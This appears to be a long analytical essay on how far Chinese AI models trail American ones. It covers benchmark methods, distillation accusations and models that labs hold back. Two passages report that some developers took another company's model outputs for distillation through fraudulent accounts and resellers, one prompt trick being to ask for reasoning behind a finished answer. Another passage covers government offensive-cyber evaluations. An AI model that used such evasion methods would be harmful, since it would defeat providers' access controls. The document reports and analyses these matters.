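National talent counts would be more informative if they tracked where people go. A change in the share of graduates who stay in China, or a group of researchers joining the same company, is a better guide to the next few years than the total number of degrees. Using researchers' own CVs would avoid many of the errors in OpenAlex but take more work.

All of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. DeepSeek described V4 in a 2026 paper, and Moonshot published a long technical report on Kimi K3. Neither case suggests a general retreat from publishing, though two companies are too few to rule one out across the industry. American companies already disclose less. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size of several of their most demanding models or how long they trained them.

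If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their research but still released their weights, outsiders could measure a model's size, test it and probably identify the chips used to train it. They would no longer know the number of training tokens, which provides the simplest estimate of training compute, or learn about failed approaches, such as the two described in *DeepSeek-R1*. Above all, they would learn about new methods later. DeepSeek published GRPO eleven months before R1 and its network design seven months before V3, whereas weights become available only when the model does.

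## Measuring how far behind Chinese models are

In 2026, testers disagreed by months about how far the same Chinese models were behind American ones. This gap should be easier to measure than chips or researchers are to count, because anyone can test a model once its weights are released. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, its own results put the model about two months behind the best American ones, while US government tests put it eight months behind. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on one widely read index and about five months behind on another.

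Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and some comes from the rules for converting a difference in scores into months.

### How CAISI measures the lag

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

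To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI observes only which tasks each model solved, and its software looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together. Because the method also estimates difficulty, it can compare models that took different tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap. CAISI's chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

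Each domain has the same weight, which is split equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks that tested abstract reasoning, so it counted for about as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together.

CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) V4-Pro scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points means

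10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times the odds.

On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, about 60%. On very easy tasks the two are almost equal. The gap in overall test scores is usually smaller, because most tests include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4-Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about four times V4-Pro's.

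To convert points into months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with about the same capability. V4-Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI gives V4-Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points, or about two weeks at that pace. This margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which can change the result by much more than two weeks.

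### Where the two-month figure came from

According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4-Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own test scores show how both conclusions are possible.

| Test | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
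| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4-Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but was far behind on the first three tests. DeepSeek's report did not feature any of those three, so anyone who read only that report could reasonably have concluded that V4-Pro had nearly caught up.

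DeepSeek does not seem to have misreported anything. CAISI repeated the company's GPQA-Diamond test to check that its copy of the model was working properly, and got the same result. But several public tests had become too easy to separate the best models. When GPT-5.5 gets 100% and V4-Pro gets 97%, the scores don't show how much harder a question GPT-5.5 could have answered.

One explanation for the pattern is that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known public benchmarks, which would not help on held-out ones. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is based on public challenges. Distillation may also make a model's scores uneven.

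### Objections to CAISI's results

Few people outside the US government can check PortBench. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* gave a "less-charitable reading" of CAISI's report, which was that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. The commenter also thought a Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion, since testers can unintentionally bias the result by overlooking faults in the set-up for some models.

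A test's set-up can affect a model's scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Zhipu model, used a special prompt for mathematics that the company had supplied. Without it, the model's scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI deserves credit for using the prompt and reporting the difference, but a careless tester could easily have made the model look weaker.

The secrecy objection applies fully only to PortBench. An independent foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2, and V4-Pro's poor result in cybersecurity came from a public test. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results, but outsiders cannot verify this. Publishing PortBench would let outsiders check the results on it, but would also let developers train on it.

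Other critics point out that CAISI is an interested party. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes it as likely to have "its own political agenda". CAISI's parent department has given critics some reason to think so. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The evaluation found the largest gap in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, but it did not express the lag in months.

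CAISI's later findings are harder to explain as propaganda. In July 2026, it judged that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, down from the eight it had reported for V4-Pro. In cybersecurity it put the lag at only four months. However, the July results leave out abstract reasoning, where V4-Pro had done very badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4-Pro 44%, so the newer model was no better there. Part of the reduction in the lag may therefore come from the change of tests.

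Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a partial check. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro matched an American model five months older on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. In a longer exercise, it did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best American one in the field. AISI warned that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not adapted its set-up to each of them. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at or slightly above the high end of these results, but the two institutes measured different things, since AISI tested only cybersecurity.

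The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart shows the Chinese falling further behind, whereas an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap. Both charts could be right. If Chinese models follow the same path as American ones with a constant delay,

gap in points = American progress per month × lag in months.

When American models improve faster, the gap in points widens even if the lag in months stays the same. An eight-month lag is 240 points if American models gain 30 points a month and 432 points if they gain 54. Artificial Analysis also uses an index that runs from 0 to 100, which shrinks the differences between the strongest models as they approach the top. In its text, CAISI describes an American lead of roughly eight months and does not say that the lead in months is growing.

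CAISI's cost comparisons are more open to criticism. In September 2025, it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, which was surprising because DeepSeek is known for low prices. In May 2026, it compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI, by contrast, paid $0.28 per task for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

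These results come from comparisons with different models. AISI compared V4-Pro with the leading American model that V4-Pro had matched in cybersecurity. CAISI first removed every American model that cost significantly more per token or performed significantly worse, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This method could hardly have shown V4-Pro to be dozens of times cheaper. But it is useful to buyers, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's scale, close to V4-Pro's 800, and anyone who needed only that level could have chosen it.

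### Epoch AI's index

Like CAISI, Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but it works with a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task. It also estimates how sharply each benchmark distinguishes weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50% and α is this sharpness. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

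Epoch AI measures the lag for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese score and finding how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14, the figures used to judge forecasts made before 2025. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, was released in November 2025 and scored 145.1. That falls between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 144.0 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, which reached 146.8 in April, so Kimi was about seven months behind. CAISI did not give a lag for the model, but reported that it remained below Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, in cybersecurity and software engineering. This puts Kimi at least five and a half months behind on those tasks. On one set of mathematics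 problems, it beat GPT-5.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones between January and May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result is a fair guide to China's lag. Epoch AI repeatedly redrew its benchmark scores at random and recalculated its index each time. An open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up if it beat an earlier American model in at least 5% of these trials. The average lag under this rule was four months. It rose to six months, using the same data, when the open-weight model's main score had to be higher than the American model's.

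Epoch AI thinks even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and American companies do not always release their best models.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, got a similar answer from a different kind of test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. So the lag was

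5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

This also depends on the assumed pace. If the length doubled every four months, the same difference would amount to 3.2 months.

Testers cannot avoid these problems by using one fixed set of tests for every year. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call that a mistake, because every benchmark is "a product of a particular era". A test that was hard in 2023 is too easy for 2026 models, and almost every older model would have scored zero on a test written for the newest ones. CAISI and Epoch AI therefore link old and new tests through models that have been run on both.

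### Why 2.7% of an Arena score means nothing

The smallest estimate of the gap in common use is the Stanford AI Index's 2.7%, the source of headlines that China had nearly caught up. It comes from the ratings on Chatbot Arena, where the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points. The chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%.

Unlike this number, the percentage is meaningless, because the ratings have no natural zero. The leading models' ratings are around 1,450 only because of where the site chose to start its scale. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the American lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to almost 9%, but in both cases each model would win exactly as often as before. The same faulty arithmetic would make GPT-5.5, rated 1,260 on CAISI's scale, 58% better than V4-Pro.

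In February 2025 the American lead on the site had been only 23 points. By this measure, the gap widened slightly over the following year, despite claims that it had almost disappeared.

A 56% win rate is also compatible with a lag of many months, because users mostly judge whether they like an answer, and many of their questions are easy enough for both models. CAISI uses the same 400-point convention, but its points measure the odds of solving a task, so its 460 points are not comparable with the Arena's 39.

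### The lag from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table compares the main Chinese models since R1 with the American models they matched. Where the result is given as a minimum, the Chinese model was still weaker than the American model listed.

| Chinese model | Measure | American model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Release dates | o1-preview | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | CAISI, cybersecurity and software | Opus 4 | At least 3 months |
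| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI, cybersecurity and software | Opus 4 | At least 5.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI's index | Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Epoch AI's index | GPT-5.1 to Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
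| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The lag appears to grow or shrink depending on which rows are compared. It doubles from the figure based on R1's release date to CAISI's result for V4-Pro. On Epoch AI's index alone, it falls from 7 months to 5. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

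Two models released in April 2026 show the contrast especially clearly. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4-Pro, and Epoch AI's index put it five months behind. CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had ever evaluated and put it eight months behind. An analyst's figure for China's lag that week could therefore have differed by three months depending on the source.

### Kimi K3 as a second test

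Kimi K3 could be used to test these estimates, as R1 could not, because several organisations had published figures by July 2026. On 8 July, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models was four or six months, depending on the rule used. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute described the conventional wisdom as six to eight months. By these estimates, the next leading Chinese model would match an American model released between mid-November 2025 and mid-March 2026.

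Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week old. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Fedasiuk, who wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", as saying that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) found K3's scores exceptionally strong but noticed some brittleness, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

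The most careful early estimate came from a blogger. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured the lag on two scales:

- On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old. This gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.
- On Epoch AI's index, a preliminary score of 155.5 placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. This gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

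Scaling01 preferred the second scale. Agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, which scaling01 considered a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. K3 was much weaker at research-level mathematics, where it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was similarly weighted, with 24 tests of vision or agents, none of cybersecurity, and little serious mathematics.

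The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months leaves out much of the uncertainty, since the 90% confidence interval for K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 would have been level with GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks old, at the top of the interval and with GPT-5.2, which was seven months old, at the bottom. Most of the interval still falls within the range implied by the earlier estimates.

Guesses of K3's score on Epoch AI's index were higher than the preliminary result, the opposite of the error forecasters made in 2024. Scaling01's readers expected 158 to 159, and scaling01 would have said 156 to 157. At OpenAI's recent pace of about 14 points a year, the readers' overestimate amounts to two to three months of progress.

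All these lags measure the time since American models were as good as the Chinese one is now. A policymaker may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and expected them to reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, by March 2027. That is a gap of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking one. The forecast's 90% range runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

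The governments tested K3 quickly. On 23 July, a week after the announcement and before the weights were due, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results in one domain:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of finding ways to exploit software flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
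| Tasks in that test with the most serious outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. It clearly outperformed the previous open-weight leader but clearly trailed the American leaders. A separate evaluation by the security laboratory Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern. K3 improved on GLM-5.2 in one suite, where GLM-5.2 had solved no challenges, but K3 produced no verified solution in a harder suite.

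The joint assessment has several limits, most of which UK AISI and CAISI stated themselves. They ran few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cybersecurity estimate for K3 is based on one benchmark. The simulated network had no active defenders. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the public versions would have done less. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, which may penalise a model that writes a lot.

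A score in one domain can't show that K3 was five months behind in general, but it was enough to refute the claim that China had caught up in every domain. In January 2025, the government had only DeepSeek's own account of R1.

K3 mainly surprised people who followed Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch AI's index, it arrived slightly earlier than the usual pattern suggested. The existing estimates were therefore reasonably accurate, though a forecaster who relied only on CAISI's May estimate of eight months would have been off by about three months.

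### What happened after K3

For two months after Kimi K3's release, Chinese companies released only smaller models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. 佘 (2026) described growing doubts in China about whether the country's models could still compete, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis said K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three.

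Once again, the result depended on the tests. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index that combined ten evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On that day one could fairly call it level with the American frontier, at least for the kind of work in the index. But it used 150 million tokens to complete the evaluations, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so a tester with a strict token limit might have ranked it lower.

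By early December the gap was wide again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same company's index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and calculated on 3 December that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The date of a measurement matters so much because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. If Chinese developers release a new best model every k months, and each one is L months behind when it comes out, the average lag is

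L + k/2.

K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index at its release, and K3.1 Pro followed just over three months later. If no other Chinese model did better in between, the lag had grown to about eight months by 22 October and averaged about six and a half over the period. Measurements taken on the day of K3's release and the day before K3.1 Pro's would then have differed by about three months, even with the same tests and rules.

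## What a released model does not show

Even if testers agreed on the tests, the rules and the date, they would learn only how good one Chinese model was. They would not learn how its developer had made it. This matters because a company that took much of its model's skill from American models may be less capable on its own than the score suggests. Testers would also not learn what laboratories in either country had finished but not released.

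### How distillation works

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong teacher model and saves the answers. The developer then trains its own student model to predict those answers token by token, as it would with text from the web. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns the intermediate steps too.

This is much easier than discovering the steps through reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, the chance that a group of 16 attempts, the number in R1's training, contains a right answer is

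1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6%.

In the other 98% of groups, every attempt is wrong, so there is no success to learn from. A teacher's solution may be thousands of tokens long, and the student learns something from each token.

DeepSeek measured the difference on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 questions. The same model solved 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. At that size, a company that did no reasoning research could therefore have beaten one that did. But someone had to build R1 first, and the model trained on its outputs still scored below R1's 79.8%.

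A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts or write new problems for it to practise on. The student then learns partly by trial and error, and might surpass its teacher on some tasks. Distillation can therefore contribute a little or a lot to a model's abilities, and an analyst can't tell how much just from knowing that a company used it.

### The evidence about V3 and R1

The day after V3's release, *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the model identified itself as ChatGPT, the first public hint that DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This could have happened by accident, since the web is full of those answers and developers cannot filter them all out. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that models trained on such text by accident would not necessarily reproduce OpenAI's customised messages.

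Two days after the market fall, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing "indications" of distillation and would share more when it knew more (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence", but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed R1 paper. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3's base version included AI-generated text. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added any in the last phase of that training.

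The best support for the denial is R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1-Zero's mathematics scores rose without any worked examples. V3 might already have absorbed such examples from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the procedure on a small Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024. That model could not have learned from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released a month later. After the training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on the 2025 questions, against 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own tuned version. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so nobody could simply copy it.

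Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had repeated the recipe, and their results suggested to him that DeepSeek had not needed those examples.

However, the denial covers only reasoning examples from one company, not how DeepSeek taught V3 to hold a conversation. R1's training reused some of V3's examples of ordinary writing, so ChatGPT may have influenced R1's prose even if it did not influence its mathematics. The evidence favours DeepSeek on mathematics and programming, the abilities that caused the surprise.

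### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made more specific claims in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Taipei Times (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to train R1's successor. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, in The News, describes DeepSeek employees who wrote code to collect model outputs automatically and accessed the models through third parties that hid where the requests came from.

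Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column compares each company's total with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its own distilled models.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the three | Main targets | Multiple of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
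| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, tool use, coding, vision | 4 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 79% | Agentic coding, tool use | 16 |

Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. One technique was to give Claude a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

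Outsiders cannot check these counts, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for export controls. Still, OpenAI has made similar claims about DeepSeek, and Yusuf Mahmood told the same House committee in April that Google and xAI had also made accusations.

The US government endorsed the charge on 8 September 2026 in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" (Osmonbekov, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026).

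The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original R1. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates such as R1-0528 and V3.1, or have combined evidence from several periods.

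The agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That was enough time to refine K3 with the data, but probably too little to train a model of its size from scratch.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But even ten billion tokens of that data would have cost only $150,000, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens.

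### How much distillation contributed

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, leaves little doubt that training Chinese models on the output of US models is common. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages and using them to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 in a similar way in 2025.

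Reuters' sources disagreed about how important distillation was. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous. The official was reporting a government's belief, while the other two knew the companies better and perhaps had a reason to defend them.

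The volumes are not decisive either. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, argues that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on V4, and that Moonshot and MiniMax had used it far more broadly. But a small number of examples can matter if they come at the right point. DeepSeek needed only a few thousand to make R1's reasoning readable, far fewer than the 150,000 exchanges. On the other hand, some of the traffic may have been unrelated to training. The agencies mention that MiniMax's staff also used Anthropic's coding tool for everyday programming.

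Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to the idea that all Chinese labs distill, because Anthropic had named only three companies out of many. The agencies' list of six companies weakens this objection but does not refute it, because the six probably rely on American models to very different degrees.

### Telling distilled ability from home-grown ability

People most often cite uneven results as a sign of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to the security association ASIS. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this to K3, which did well on general tests but badly at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs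 would see few good examples of that skill.

The explanation fits K3 but not Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The agencies also accused Zhipu of distillation, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weak at abstract puzzles, which are not a subject that filters block. A lab's own training produces uneven results too. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME but only 49% to V3's 42% on a software engineering test, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Uneven scores are therefore weak evidence of distillation, but a good reason to distrust a single average.

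Researchers have also looked for traces of the teacher in a student's writing. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words and phrases were unreliable on their own, but that students did pick up their teachers' grammatical patterns. The study assumed that the investigator already had a list of possible teachers. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), distillation is difficult to detect from the finished model alone, and easier to detect by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself and measuring which teacher's answers it has become more likely to produce.

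Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, built a formal test for distillation. They trained some small "shadow" models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on correct answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. The test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so it would wrongly flag about one undistilled model in 50. The suspect models had 3 billion parameters, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion. Repeating the experiment at that scale would cost far more than most investigators could pay.

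A positive result would also become harder to interpret. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A Chinese company can distill another Chinese company's model, which may itself have been distilled from Claude. None of these methods measures how much worse the student model would have been without its teacher.

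The replications of R1 are better evidence than DeepSeek's own account of how it trained the model. If outsiders follow a published recipe without a teacher model and get a similar improvement, the developer did not need distillation to get it, even if it used distillation anyway. Such replications require a developer that publishes its methods and a laboratory that can afford to try them.

The strongest test would be to cut off access and see what happens. If a share s of Chinese progress depends on American models, then after t months without them

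increase in lag = s × t.

If testers can reliably notice a change of three months, and half of China's progress came from distillation, they would notice the effect of a cut-off after six months. If the share were a tenth, it would take them two and a half years. The essay *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) predicts that a cut-off would have little effect. It accepts that American outputs are useful for starting a model's training in reasoning but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

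Nobody has run this test cleanly. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers get around the ban, and one of their networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Even if the ban were fully enforced, Chinese companies would still have the answers from Claude that they have already saved.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All the lags measured so far run from one public release to another. But a company may finish a model months before it lets anyone use it, because it is testing the model's safety, has too few chips to serve it or wants to use it privately. The lag between the dates when the two models were finished is

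true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model on 1 November and releases it on 1 December. The public lag is seven months, but the Chinese company finished ten months after the American one (7 + 4 − 1). If both companies had waited equally long before release, the public lag would equal the true lag. If the release dates were the same but the Chinese company had waited four months and the American company one, the true lag would be four months.

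A four-month delay between having a model and releasing it is realistic. OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024 and released a somewhat different version of the model in April 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, about seven months after o3's release, and it still scored slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index. Measured from OpenAI's announcement, the gap was more than ten months, minus however long Moonshot had the model before releasing it.

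The delay was even longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. A Chinese model first overtook it on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, 14 months after its release and 21 months after the end of its training. Joe Tsai's estimate of "possibly two years", from the previous month, is much closer to the second figure. Tsai didn't say which lag he meant, and most of his listeners could only have compared public models.

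The correction matters most when the public gap is small. Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (July 2026) that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. If the American delay were four months and the Chinese delay one month, a public lag of six weeks would mean a true lag of four and a half months. Chow also named control of access to frontier American models as an open question for Washington. Stricter control would probably lengthen the American delay and make public comparisons less informative.

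Distillation makes this worse, because a Chinese laboratory that depends on distilling American models can't start until it gains access to them at release. If it always needs five months after that, the public lag stays at five months however long the American company waits to release its model. Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the true lag, but outside testers would not notice the increase.

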